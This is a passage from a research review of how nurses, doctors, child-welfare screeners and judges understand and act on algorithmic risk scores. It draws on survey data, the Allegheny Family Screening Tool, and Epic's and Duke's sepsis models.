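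*Nurses' daily AI use doubles* (Twenter, 2026) reports that 32 percent of nurses use AI daily, mainly for patient education, communication and administrative tasks. *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a March 2026 US Census Bureau survey of 6,277 employed adults, in which people in health care practice and support roles reported less AI use at work than people in other occupations.

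### Who has had training

Surveys of training have covered GPs, nurses and state employees. Blease and colleagues asked 1,005 GPs whether they had taken part in any professional training on generative AI from their employer. Two studies, *Nurses’ AI training acceptance and tool usage* and *Artificial intelligence literacy and influencing factors among clinical nurses in southeastern China*, cover nurses in China. The review *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* cites a study of nurses in Iran, and Government Technology reports on New York State employees who joined a training pilot.

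| Source | Who answered | Training counted | Share without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blease and colleagues | 1,005 GPs in the UK | Employer's training on generative AI | 95% |
| *Nurses’ AI training acceptance and tool usage* | 591 nurses in three Chinese provinces | Any AI training | 74% |
| *Artificial intelligence literacy and influencing factors among clinical nurses in southeastern China* | 366 nurses | AI-related training | 81% |
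| *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* | Nurses in one Iranian hospital study | Any earlier AI training | 94% |
| Government Technology | New York State staff entering a pilot | Any earlier training | 87% |

The training question in the GP survey covered only employers' courses, so a doctor who had learned about generative AI from a professional body or a medical school would count as untrained. Also, 44 percent of respondents were partners or principals, who run their practices and may have no employer to train them. Respondents who had received training were more likely to use generative AI, but so were the few whose employer had prohibited it, so the survey can't show that training led to use.

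Staff who answer "yes" when a survey asks whether they have had any training may have attended an hour's webinar or a term of classes, and the course may have covered interpreting results or only writing prompts and protecting data. In an Eagle Hill Consulting survey reported by FEDweek, 61 percent of US government employees who used AI at work had learned on their own.

Few of these studies have a true response rate. About 25,600 GPs were active on the website that hosted Blease and colleagues' survey. Of these, 1,141 opened the survey, which closed once 1,005 had finished. The paper's participation and completion rates, both 94 percent, leave out everyone who ignored the invitation. Similarly, the 97.6 percent "effective recovery rate" in the study from southeastern China is the share of the 375 participating nurses whose questionnaires were valid.

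Self-selection could distort the InnovateUS result much more than the GP survey's. If GPs who had training from an employer were twice as likely as other GPs to complete the survey, the true share with such training would be about 3 percent instead of 5. If they were half as likely, it would be about 10 percent. The true share of public servants who had never used generative AI would be about 34 percent if such people were twice as likely as others to take an InnovateUS course, and about 68 percent if they were half as likely. The GP survey is therefore good evidence that training from employers was rare in early 2025, but the InnovateUS data don't establish whether most US public servants are new to generative AI.

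There is less information on how whole countries compare. The World Health Organization's European office (WHO/Europe) surveyed governments in 2024 and 2025. ICT&health's *Only 8% of WHO Europe states have health AI strategies* (2025) reports that 64 percent of the 50 states that took part already used AI-assisted diagnostics. According to NDTV, the figure was 74 percent in the European Union, where nearly half of countries had created professional roles for AI and data science in health and several planned to introduce or expand training. These figures count countries, so one with diagnostic software in a few hospitals counts the same as one that uses it everywhere. They also don't show how many nurses in each country have had any training.

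### General courses and training in a particular tool

General AI literacy is the knowledge and skill needed to use AI systems with an understanding of their limits. A course in it might explain how software learns from past records, why chatbots invent facts and which data staff must not paste into them. The nurse from the opening example could get full marks in such a course and still misread the 7. Training in the particular tool would cover that the ward's scale stops at 10 and that a 7 means calling a doctor.

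Most of the evidence concerns general training. InnovateUS teaches AI to staff from many agencies, who go back to different software. The survey by Blease and colleagues covered generative AI tools as a group, although 71 percent of the GPs who used any had used ChatGPT and 18 percent had used Heidi Health. WHO/Europe advises governments to train health workers in AI fundamentals, ethics and data governance, according to UNRIC's *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems*. Such training could help staff ask better questions about a score, but they would still need someone to tell them what the score means.

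In 2024, the AMA asked physicians what would matter to them in adopting an AI tool. Proper training on the tools in use was important to 84 percent, but 76 percent also wanted a tool to be intuitive and require no special training. Only 58 percent considered it important to understand the model's inputs and outputs. These preferences are compatible if doctors want a short introduction and then a tool that is easy to operate. But ease of use can hide how hard a tool's output is to interpret. A doctor needs no skill to obtain a risk score that appears automatically, but may need a good deal of explanation to know what it measures. The survey asked what physicians want, so it doesn't show how many had received such training.

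The GSA, a US federal agency, surveyed its staff about its own chatbot. Respondents were most interested in practical applications of generative AI and in guidelines for using the chatbot. Usage logs showed that about 65 percent of employees had not used it during the period studied. Logs are a better measure of use than memory, especially where people are unsure what counts as AI, but they can't show whether a user understood an answer. Inaccurate content was among the barriers respondents chose most often, at 33 percent, which suggests that a fair number at least suspected errors.

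Surveys of doctors also seldom ask about a specific AI tool. Hwang, Hejazian and colleagues (2025), in *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, reviewed 115 surveys of physicians and trainees. Of these, 101 asked about attitudes to AI in healthcare generally, and 14 asked about a specific application, such as software for reading mammograms.

### Self-rated and tested understanding

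Hwang and colleagues found 76 surveys that assessed knowledge of AI, 66 of which relied on participants' self-ratings. They pooled the studies with suitable figures and estimated that about 20 percent of physicians and trainees had high knowledge of AI and 36 percent had low knowledge. Results varied so much between studies that these averages are a poor guide to any one hospital. All the surveys used convenience samples, often recruited through the mailing list of a professional society or institution, and most of the researchers who ran them warned that people with strong views or more knowledge might have been more likely to respond.

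People can rate their own understanding highly and still fail a test of it. In *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*, medical students rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements including "I understand the limitations of the AI system's probabilistic reasoning". A student who mistakenly believed that an alert with 80 percent sensitivity is right 80 percent of the time could sincerely choose 7.

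Self-ratings also don't necessarily rise with seniority. In *Artificial intelligence and ChatGPT literacy among surgical healthcare professionals*, about a third of 95 consultants and specialists agreed that they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with about 45 percent of residents and 44 percent of medical students. Across all the knowledge questions, the three groups scored about the same. Yet when Hefter and colleagues tested physicians on probability problems, senior doctors made fewer confident errors than residents. These findings don't contradict each other, because the two studies measured different abilities in different people. But a hospital that used self-ratings to decide who needs training could easily choose the wrong people.

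Many staff admit that they know little about AI tools. In the State of New Jersey's *NJ State Worker Survey*, 34 percent said they knew "nothing at all" about generative AI tools and only 12 percent said they knew "a lot". *General practitioners' opinions of generative artificial intelligence in the UK* reports opinion results from the January 2025 survey of British GPs, 79 percent of whom expected to need more support or training in understanding such tools. These answers are good evidence of demand for training but weaker evidence of misreading, since a cautious person may ask for training and still interpret outputs well, while a confident person may misread them and not ask for training.

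The *NAVIGATE‐AI* review cites a study in which 62 percent of nurses were uncertain whether to trust AI recommendations on medication safety, although the tools had proved effective. The review warns that nurses who distrust an effective tool may miss valid alerts, and that those who accept its errors without question may act unsafely. A survey question about trust can't show whether a nurse doubts a tool because she knows its error rate or because nobody has explained it to her.

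Only 10 of the 76 surveys in Hwang and colleagues' review tested knowledge, and they did so by scoring answers to statements about how people define and use AI. Someone who can define machine learning may still not know what a fraud score of 7 means. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* lists more relevant skills, including interpreting positive predictive value and checking whether a tool performs worse for some groups of patients. It adds that such skills are seldom required or tested.

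A more direct test would show staff an output from the tool they use and ask what event it predicts, over what period, and how many similar flags turn out to be correct. Morgan and colleagues' survey of primary care clinicians included a question similar to the last one, and the typical answer was far too high, but the question was about a medical test and did not involve AI.

Staff who answer a survey question correctly may still not apply that knowledge when they make a decision. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment had confirmed that they knew what a deferral meant, but they still missed more of the needed treatments after a deferral.

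## Field studies in public agencies

Researchers have watched child welfare staff use a risk score on real cases and have analysed records of thousands of their decisions. Most of this work concerns one telephone hotline in Pennsylvania. Staff there knew little about how their tool worked, but their knowledge of the families made up for some of its errors.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

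Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, takes reports of suspected child maltreatment by telephone and decides which families to investigate. Since August 2016, its Department of Human Services (DHS) has given hotline staff a score that a program calculates from county records. Allegheny County DHS (2024) describes the score as estimating the probability that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years because of serious safety problems. Staff use it for reports of neglect and similar concerns, which the county may dismiss, whereas it must investigate reports of abuse.

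A call screener takes the call, looks up the people involved in the county's databases and runs the tool, which shows a single score from 1 to 20. The process from collecting the information to finishing the report takes 25 to 35 minutes on average (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*). The screener recommends whether to "screen in" the report (send it for investigation), and a supervisor makes the final decision. The caseworker who then visits the family does not see the score.

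*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, an analysis of the hotline's early decisions, describes how the first version of the tool calculated its score. For each child in a report, one model estimated the chance of removal from home and another the chance of a further report. The tool converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 based on its rank, then showed the screener the highest score any child received from either model. If the highest scores in a report were 15 for a further report and 17 for removal, the screener saw 17.

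The score is a rank, not a probability, so a 20 does not mean that removal is nearly certain. The screen shows the highest of several scores, so typical scores are above the middle of the scale. The average in Cheng and Chouldechova's data was about 13, so a screener who assumed 10 was average would see an ordinary report as risky.

When the removal score reached 18, the tool also marked the report as a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, a supervisor could override this default. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) states that staff followed the default in 61 percent of marked reports between December 2016 and November 2018. A score of 19 that came only from the model for further reports did not trigger the default, although it appeared on the screen as a higher number than a removal score of 18, which did.

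The county later revised the tool. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) lists changes to the outcomes the tool predicts, the information it uses and the policy for acting on its predictions. Staff who had worked out how the first version behaved therefore had to learn how the new one did, even if they didn't realise this.

### What the staff knew

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors at the hotline. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation with a score. They also watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in a total of 90 minutes, or one every six or seven minutes.

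The county had been using the tool for about five years by then, but most of the staff knew very little about how it worked. They remembered brief training years earlier on how to run it and view the score. Few could recall anyone with authority telling them which facts it used or how much each one counted, and one screener asked the interviewer about this.

Cheng and Chouldechova, however, describe a three-hour session that the county gave all its call screening staff before the launch. It covered what risk modelling is, how the developers built the model and how well it predicted. Both accounts can be true, because five of the nine screeners had used the tool for their entire time in the job and so probably arrived after that session, and the other four had had years to forget it.

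Without training, staff taught themselves to interpret the tool's scores. They made a game of looking through a family's history and betting on the score before they ran the tool. They discussed surprising scores with coworkers, although the official procedure assigns each report to one screener and one supervisor. Some ran the tool twice, leaving out a relative the first time, to see how much that person's records changed the result.

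These methods worked fairly well, and staff often guessed the score correctly. Kawakami and colleagues compared several of their beliefs with the tool's published documentation:

| What staff believed | How the tool worked |
|---|---|
| Earlier reports about a family raise the score | Correct |
| Younger alleged victims raise the score | Largely correct |
| More people in a report raise the score | Correct for parents, alleged perpetrators and alleged victims, but a larger number of children lowers it |
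| Use of mental health services raises the score | Records of substance abuse raise it slightly, and records of neurotic disorders lower it slightly |
| Receiving public assistance raises the score | The county stopped using welfare records in November 2018 |
| The current allegations make no difference | The broad type of allegation has counted since 2018 |

A screener who wrongly believes that having more children raises the score may discount a 17 for a mother of five. The number of children has lowered the score, so something else in the records must have raised it. The belief about public assistance was once correct, but the tool no longer counted benefits. A supervisor who still held that belief might dismiss a high score for a poor family as a penalty for claiming them.

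Staff could not explain some scores. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 on a second run with no apparent change to the information. Such episodes led some staff to distrust the tool altogether, and one screener compared using it to religious faith.

Screeners can learn to guess a score without knowing what it means. One who correctly predicts an 18 has learned how the tool ranks families, which helps in spotting an odd result, but may still not know how many children with an 18 are later removed from home. Staff had particular trouble with scores between 10 and 14 and generally disregarded them. That range includes the average, so they were ignoring the tool in many ordinary cases.

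The screeners were better informed about what the score predicted. One supervisor worried that they would take "risk" to mean immediate danger, but several knew that the score concerned removal within two years. Some objected to predicting removal at all. One argued that because only the agency can remove a child, its involvement makes removal more likely. If so, a high score partly predicts what the agency will do, and a screener who understands this has good reason not to treat the score as a measure of danger at home alone.

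### Why managers withheld the details

The people who designed and ran the tool told staff little about it because they feared that screeners who knew how it worked would enter information selectively to get the score they wanted. The concern was reasonable. One worker, who believed that the type of allegation affected the score, spoke of not wanting "to go super crazy on allegations" when that might raise the score unfairly.

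But that worker had formed the belief without a manual, so secrecy had not removed the temptation. The secrecy was also incomplete, since the county had published a list of the model's weighted variables online. Kawakami and colleagues doubt that withholding the information achieved its purpose, and they found that it left staff distrustful and ill-equipped to use the tool.

The fear of gaming is a reason to withhold the weights, but not to withhold what the score means. The county could tell screeners that an average score is about 13, or how many children with a given score are later removed, without showing anyone how to change a result. Those facts would also do the most to prevent misreadings. Several staff wanted to know the weights too, and said they would use the score better if they understood what had produced it.

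### Pressure to follow the score

Staff sometimes followed the tool without believing it. Several screeners and supervisors knew that analysts met monthly to discuss how often the hotline overrode mandatory screen-ins. Nobody had given them a limit on overrides, but they felt they had exceeded one in some months. A supervisor described screeners asking whether they had to send a report for investigation because the screen showed "high risk protocol", even when the allegation was minor and they saw no safety concern. The supervisor would help them through it, "because you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

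The screeners' question suggests some of them were unsure what the label required, and a clearer label might help. It would not help a supervisor who knows the rule allows an override but expects trouble for using it. Overrides also took more work because staff had to explain each one in writing. Staff rarely received a useful reply, and some had stopped sending comments because the replies only explained why the score was right.

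Allegheny County DHS had anticipated the problem, and its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) includes the question of whether caseworkers will be afraid to "defy the score". In the early years, staff dismissed 39 percent of the reports marked for investigation, which suggests that many were not afraid. In later interviews, staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they disagreed with the tool less often than they used to. They had become accustomed to it and no longer expected their objections to change anything.

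This pressure makes it hard to tell from a decision what a worker understands. One screener said that the score had never changed a recommendation. The researchers then watched the same screener switch from dismissing a report to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score, saying "I have to recommend it". The score was below the mandatory threshold. The screener may have misread the rule, or may have understood it and felt pressure to follow the score anyway.

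Such decisions burden families and caseworkers. Caseworkers had complained to one supervisor about investigations that seemed pointless, and the supervisor struggled to explain them to colleagues who could not see the score. When another report scored 13, the same supervisor dismissed it to spare the caseworkers.

### When the score was wrong

A software fault let researchers study what staff did with wrong scores. Until February 2019, some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero. The model could score a family with four earlier reports as if it had none, while the screener could open the county's records and see all four. Nobody at the hotline knew about the fault. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen.

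*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that, among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, staff sent almost 60 percent for investigation when the true score was higher, but only about 30 percent otherwise. The two rates would have been about the same if staff had simply followed the score they saw. Caseworkers' later decisions suggest that the staff's suspicions were justified. They opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, and for 15 percent of the others in that range. Because caseworkers don't see the score, their decisions are a fairly independent check on the staff's judgment.

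Observations at the hotline help to explain how staff managed this without needing to know the model's weights. Screeners talk to callers and can judge why they are calling. They discounted high scores that seemed to come from separated parents repeatedly reporting each other. Staff also overrode a high score that appeared to rest on the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another case the score was low, but staff sent the report for investigation because the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative whom the score did not account for.

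It is less certain whether staff noticed that particular scores were wrong. A screener who ignored the tool and judged each family on its history would produce much the same pattern. But staff as a group did not ignore the tool. In the later, fuller version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, reports that deserved a mandatory mark went for investigation 65 percent of the time before the launch and 77 percent afterwards, while the rate for other reports fell from 61 to 49 percent.

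The fault depended partly on features of the case, so families whose scores were too low may also have differed in other ways that a screener could hear on the telephone. The later version adjusts for the month, the screener and the type of allegation, and still finds that staff were more likely to investigate when the score was too low. Even so, the safest conclusion is that staff did not rely on the score alone.

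Staff compensated much less for scores that were too high than for scores that were too low. Cheng and Chouldechova compared reports with the same displayed score and similar characteristics. Staff sent a report for investigation about 12 percentage points more often when its score was too low than when it was correct, but only about 4 points less often when its score was too high. Screeners may consider it worse to miss a child in danger than to investigate a safe family, and an alarming score is hard to dismiss.

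The mandatory mark may have made this worse. When the tool showed the mark by mistake, staff seemed more likely to send the family for investigation, and the investigation seemed less likely to lead to services. Automation bias could explain this pattern, but so could the pressure that staff described. There were only 41 such reports, too few to settle whether the mark had any effect. The earlier version reported more encouraging results, with staff sending 57 percent of wrongly marked cases for investigation, compared with 66 percent of all marked cases, but the 57 percent figure must also rest on a small number of families.

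### Experience before the tool

Many of the hotline's staff had learned the job before the score existed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggested that this might explain why they coped so well with wrong scores, and that newer colleagues might do worse. To test this, Cheng and Chouldechova divided 76 screeners into 11 seniors, who had worked there before and after the score's launch, 16 juniors, who had started since, and 49 temporary or occasional staff.

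Junior screeners followed the score slightly more closely than senior ones. For otherwise similar reports, each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by about 0.8 percentage points with a senior screener and 1.1 with a junior one. Between a score of 1 and a score of 20, the chance rose by about 15 percentage points for seniors and 21 for juniors. Seniors sent more families for investigation overall, with an estimated difference of about 6 percentage points at a score of 13.

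But juniors compensated just as well as seniors for scores that were too low. Among reports without a mandatory mark, a score that was too low was associated with 14 percentage points more investigations by seniors, 15 by juniors and 14 by temporary staff, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. So screeners do not seem to need experience working without the tool to make up for its mistakes. Access to the caller and the full records may be enough.

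The result also provides no evidence that the launch training helped, since seniors, who had attended it, and juniors, who had not, did equally well. The comparison is rough because the county may have trained its later recruits separately, and seniors had more experience. Supervisors also said they sometimes gave seniors the more complex cases, which could explain part of the difference in how often the two groups investigated. The study measured how closely staff followed the score, not whether their decisions were right.

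No study of the hotline could isolate the effect of understanding the tool. That would require explaining the score to some screeners and not to others, and ideally showing both groups a few wrong scores, which would be indefensible with real children. Researchers have instead tested training in an experiment modelled on child welfare screening. Evaluations of the tool's results don't isolate the effect either. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) measured outcomes such as whether screeners sent more higher-risk children for investigation and whether later reports and removals fell. Those figures could improve even if every screener misread the score, as long as the mandatory mark pushed screeners towards the right families.

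### Social workers elsewhere

Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed 13 children's services practitioners about three tools at four sites in the UK and the US. Nine said they combined the tool with their own judgement, five said it made no difference to their decisions, and one deferred to it. Two people fit more than one description. At two of the sites the tool was not yet part of daily work, so practitioners there could only say what they expected to do.

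Deference may be more common than these answers suggest. The one practitioner who deferred had first said that the tool's flags would not guide her decision. Snow then described a case in which the practitioner had met a child and had no worries, but the tool showed five flags. The practitioner said she would investigate immediately. Snow suspects that ordinary caution explains this answer as much as automation bias does. The Allegheny screener who denied ever changing a recommendation, and later changed one, also shows how unreliable such self-descriptions can be. At least one practitioner had been told in training not to base decisions solely on the tool, which would discourage anyone from admitting to doing so.

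The clearest cases of interpretation bias were among practitioners who ignored their tool because of limitations it did not have. One would not let the score change a decision, believing it was based on old, fixed data, but the data were regularly updated. Others thought a computer could not take account of written observations from home visits, but both AI tools in the study used case notes.

Practitioners who combined a tool with their own judgement could usually name its main data sources and, if it was an AI tool, what it predicted. Snow cannot say whether understanding the tool led them to use it or whether people who found it useful made the effort to understand it. Training did not explain the difference, because understanding ranged from very good to almost none among practitioners with the same training in the same tool.

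Seven of the nine who understood the tool also showed signs of bias when Snow gave them imaginary cases. In one, the tool rated a boy as low risk apart from poor school attendance, but the office had wrongly closed an almost identical case the week before. Several said this would make them more cautious. Snow treats their caution as a bias towards vivid memories, but allows that it may have been a sensible response to new evidence about the tool.

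Allegheny staff did not send 39 percent of marked reports for investigation, despite a mandatory rule. Snow describes this as 39 percent of practitioners not following the rule, and suggests that it points to widespread algorithm aversion. Because the figure is a share of reports, it could come from a few people overriding often or from everyone overriding sometimes. Some of the marks were also wrong, and overriding those would not show aversion.

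These studies may also give too favourable a picture of public agencies. Kawakami and colleagues note that agencies seldom let researchers watch their staff at work, and one that does is probably more confident in its practices than most. Researchers might have found different practices in the offices behind the Dutch childcare benefits scandal than at the Allegheny hotline.

### Judges

Court records show that the freedom to override a tool can also increase unequal treatment. Cheng and Chouldechova describe Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the state recommended the same treatment for Black and white defendants at the same risk level. Judges in whiter counties were more willing to follow the default of releasing low-risk defendants. For moderate-risk defendants, the default was release without a money bond, and judges overrode it more often when the defendant was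 Black. Racial gaps among low- and moderate-risk defendants widened after the policy began.

This could be selective adherence, but the records do not show what the judges thought the scores meant. Part of the gap arose because judges followed the policy more closely in some counties than in others, which would affect Black and white defendants unequally even if every judge treated the two groups alike.

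In Allegheny County, by contrast, staff discretion made the racial gap in investigations smaller than the tool alone would have. After the launch, staff sent 62 percent of reports about Black children and 53 percent of other reports for investigation. The later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* estimates that the shares would have been 66 and 51 percent if the county had investigated the reports with the highest scores. The actual gap of 9 percentage points was the same as before the launch. The different results in Kentucky and Pennsylvania suggest that the effect of discretion depends on how people use it, and that an agency has to check its own records to learn what the effect is there.

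Risk scores have rarely reduced the number of people in jail, although many reformers expected them to. Researchers including Stevenson and Doleac attribute this largely to judges varying so much in whether they follow the scores. A tool's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what will happen once an agency's staff start using it.

Judges in Maryland faced a problem similar to the Allegheny software fault when people miscalculated recommended sentences. Bushway and colleagues found in 2012 that judges tended to follow recommendations that were too lenient for violent offences, but discounted those that were too severe. The Allegheny hotline staff had more trouble with errors that favoured intervention. People in both places resisted some errors and let others through, so an agency cannot count on human review to catch every kind of mistake.

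### When the agency doesn't know how the tool works

Allegheny County's managers could have explained the score to their staff, but other agencies buy software whose workings the maker keeps secret. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, a city agency that matches job seekers with employers. Its analysts choose keywords and filters, and a commercial platform called TalentClue returns a list of candidates. The agency had no access to the platform's rules for matching and ranking, so it could not have taught them to its analysts.

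The analysts also had no record of whom the search had left out, so an analyst who took the list to be everyone suitable for the job could not have discovered the error. A hotline screener who doubts a score can look up the family, but an analyst in Barcelona could not look up a candidate whose name never appeared. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6 percent of the city's labour force but were absent from the recruitment data. People and software both shaped who reached each stage, so the audit can't show how far the software was responsible. It also can't show what analysts believed about their lists.

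### Generated text in social work

Research on LLMs in social work has so far focused more on the tools than on how staff interpret them. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that worried about staying involved with some families for too long. They used an LLM to find case notes relevant to the goals in each family's service plan, and compared its choices with their own labels. The LLM could help show whether a case was progressing or had gone off course, but it missed developments that took a social worker's training to recognise, which were the ones staff would have wanted help with.

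This leaves room for a misreading that the study did not test. A plan might require a father to learn to control his anger, and the notes might record that he attended every session of a course. If software marks the goal as progressing, a busy supervisor could conclude that the children are safer, when the mark only means that the notes record relevant activity. But a supervisor who ignored all such marks might overlook a family for whom nobody had arranged the course.

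Staff who read generated text may also lack the knowledge that protected families in Allegheny County, where screeners had spoken to the caller and could open the original records. Similarly, a social worker who uses AI to transcribe a home visit has heard the conversation and can correct the transcript the same day, but a colleague who takes over the case a year later has only the text.

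## Field studies in hospitals and clinics

Hospital records rarely show what staff thought an AI output meant, but some researchers have watched staff at work or interviewed them. At Duke University Hospital, for example, nurses told interviewers that some doctors thought a warning about the next few hours described the patient's current condition.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient record software, released a model that scores patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, 843 of which involved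 sepsis. It therefore flagged 33 percent of the stays with sepsis (its sensitivity), and 12 percent of the stays it flagged involved sepsis (its positive predictive value).

An alert raised a patient's chance of sepsis only from 7 to 12 percent, and the absence of one lowered it only to about 5 percent. About seven in eight flagged patients did not have sepsis, so a nurse who assumed that a flagged patient probably had it would usually have been wrong. The model also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, so a nurse could not safely treat the absence of an alert as an all-clear. Only 183 flagged patients, or about one for every 38 alerts, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time.

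A high dismissal rate is weak evidence that staff misread the alerts, because so many were false that staff who understood them could also have dismissed most of them.

The model's prediction target was also easy to misunderstand. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, and the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a researcher calling that definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The researcher said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides were measuring different things. The model also counted antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, so a score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. A nurse who took that rise as new evidence would be counting the doctor's suspicion twice.

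Accuracy varied greatly between hospitals. One common measure is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it, so guessing at random would give 0.5. Wong, Otles and colleagues found 0.63, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites results from 0.47 to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It learns from each hospital's own records and, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), predicts sepsis as doctors define it, by signs of infection and failing organs. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 were still using the old one.

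Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the same measure of accuracy, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. They also calculated the cut-off score the new version would need at each site to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

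| Health system | Cut-off score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | Scores above the cut-off for each one followed by sepsis within 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 69 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 60 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 24 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 43 |

A score of 20 is above the cut-off in Michigan and far below it at Emory, which could mislead a nurse who moves between them. A score's meaning also depends on the time period considered. In Oregon, about a quarter of flagged patients developed sepsis at some point in their stay, but less than 2 percent of high scores were followed by sepsis within four hours.

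A missing score can also mislead. The new version can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available. In Michigan, 30 percent of sepsis cases met the definition during that period.

Epic said in a statement, which Vaidya reported in April 2026, that a meta-analysis of its prediction tools had mostly covered first-generation models. The company said that it, too, advises hospitals to test the tools locally. Local tests give a hospital better information about a score to pass on to its staff. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not study whether staff understood the new scores or whether fewer patients died.

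### Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital built its own sepsis model and assigned a small group of nurses to pass its warnings to doctors. Sepsis Watch, which went live in the emergency department in November 2018, predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis within four hours. It shows each patient as a coloured card, with black for patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis and red, orange and yellow for high, medium and low risk. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team monitors the cards on a tablet, reads the records of patients with black or red cards and calls the emergency doctor, who decides on treatment.

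The nurses received much more training than the doctors on Sepsis Watch, a deep learning tool for sepsis. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes in-person sessions in which nurses reviewed how to diagnose and treat sepsis, practised on a test version with invented patients and discussed who was responsible for what. Doctors heard about the tool at faculty meetings and by email. The project team never used the term "artificial intelligence" with staff, and called Sepsis Watch a tool to support them.

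For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors within six months of the launch. Both groups had seen figures on the model's overall performance, but said they knew too little to judge whether it was valid. One nurse said many people, including emergency doctors, didn't understand that the tool was predictive. According to the nurse, they saw stable vital signs and held off treatment, although the aim was to act before the patient became unstable. This is interpretation bias if the doctors took "high risk" to describe the patient's present state. But this is one nurse's account, and some doctors may have understood the prediction and doubted it.

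Doctors also asked the nurses why a patient who did not look septic had a red card, and the nurses didn't know. Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." The hospital's leaders had put positive predictive value ahead of explainability because the treatment for sepsis is largely the same whatever the cause. That was a sensible basis for choosing a model, but it left nurses to defend scores they could not explain.

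Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, call what the nurses did "repair work", the often unnoticed effort of fitting a new system into existing relationships. Nurses waited so they could discuss several patients in one call, avoided calling just before a shift change and opened with a detail from the patient's record to show they had read it. Some waited for more test results before they felt confident enough to call, which used up part of the time the early warning was meant to gain. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that if a doctor wasn't worried about sepsis, the nurse would not argue. A call that led to no treatment could therefore reflect the doctor's good judgement, the doctor's misreading or the nurse's deference.

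At least one doctor with little training in the tool noticed that ordering blood cultures reliably brought a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. Sendak and colleagues confirm that the model used tests and treatments that doctors order when they suspect sepsis, so the doctor was right to see such a call as partly a result of the order. Hotline screeners in Allegheny County similarly learned to guess what had raised a family's score.

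Patients received recommended care more often after the launch. Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis* reports that the hospital completed the recommended set of treatments for an average of 28 percent of sepsis patients from 2016 to the launch, and for 63 percent in the following months. The size of the improvement depends on the measure and the period, however. Sendak and colleagues found that in the six months from March 2018, 51 percent of patients already received three main items (antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures) within three hours. There was no control group, the hospital had also introduced the telephone calls and weekly performance reports, and none of these figures measure survival.

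The project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, so a hospital that only buys the software shouldn't expect the same result. Another programme, described in *Emergency department nurse-led systematic nursing model for septic shock* (2026), trained all its nurses for two weeks and required them to score at least 85 percent on a written test and pass a practical one. The course covered sepsis criteria, treatment, communication and how to respond to an electronic alarm.

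### Alerts that nurses screen or obey

At some hospitals, nurses decide which alerts to pass on to doctors. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that emergency nurses passed on about 55 percent of a sepsis model's alerts. Patients whose alerts reached a doctor were more likely to receive antibiotics in time, and deaths from sepsis fell after the model was introduced. But nurses may have passed on the clearest cases, which doctors would have treated quickly anyway.

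The other 45 percent of alerts are harder to interpret. A nurse who did not pass one on may have examined the patient and correctly ruled out sepsis, or may have seen normal vital signs and forgotten that the alert was a forecast. The hospital's records would look the same in both cases.

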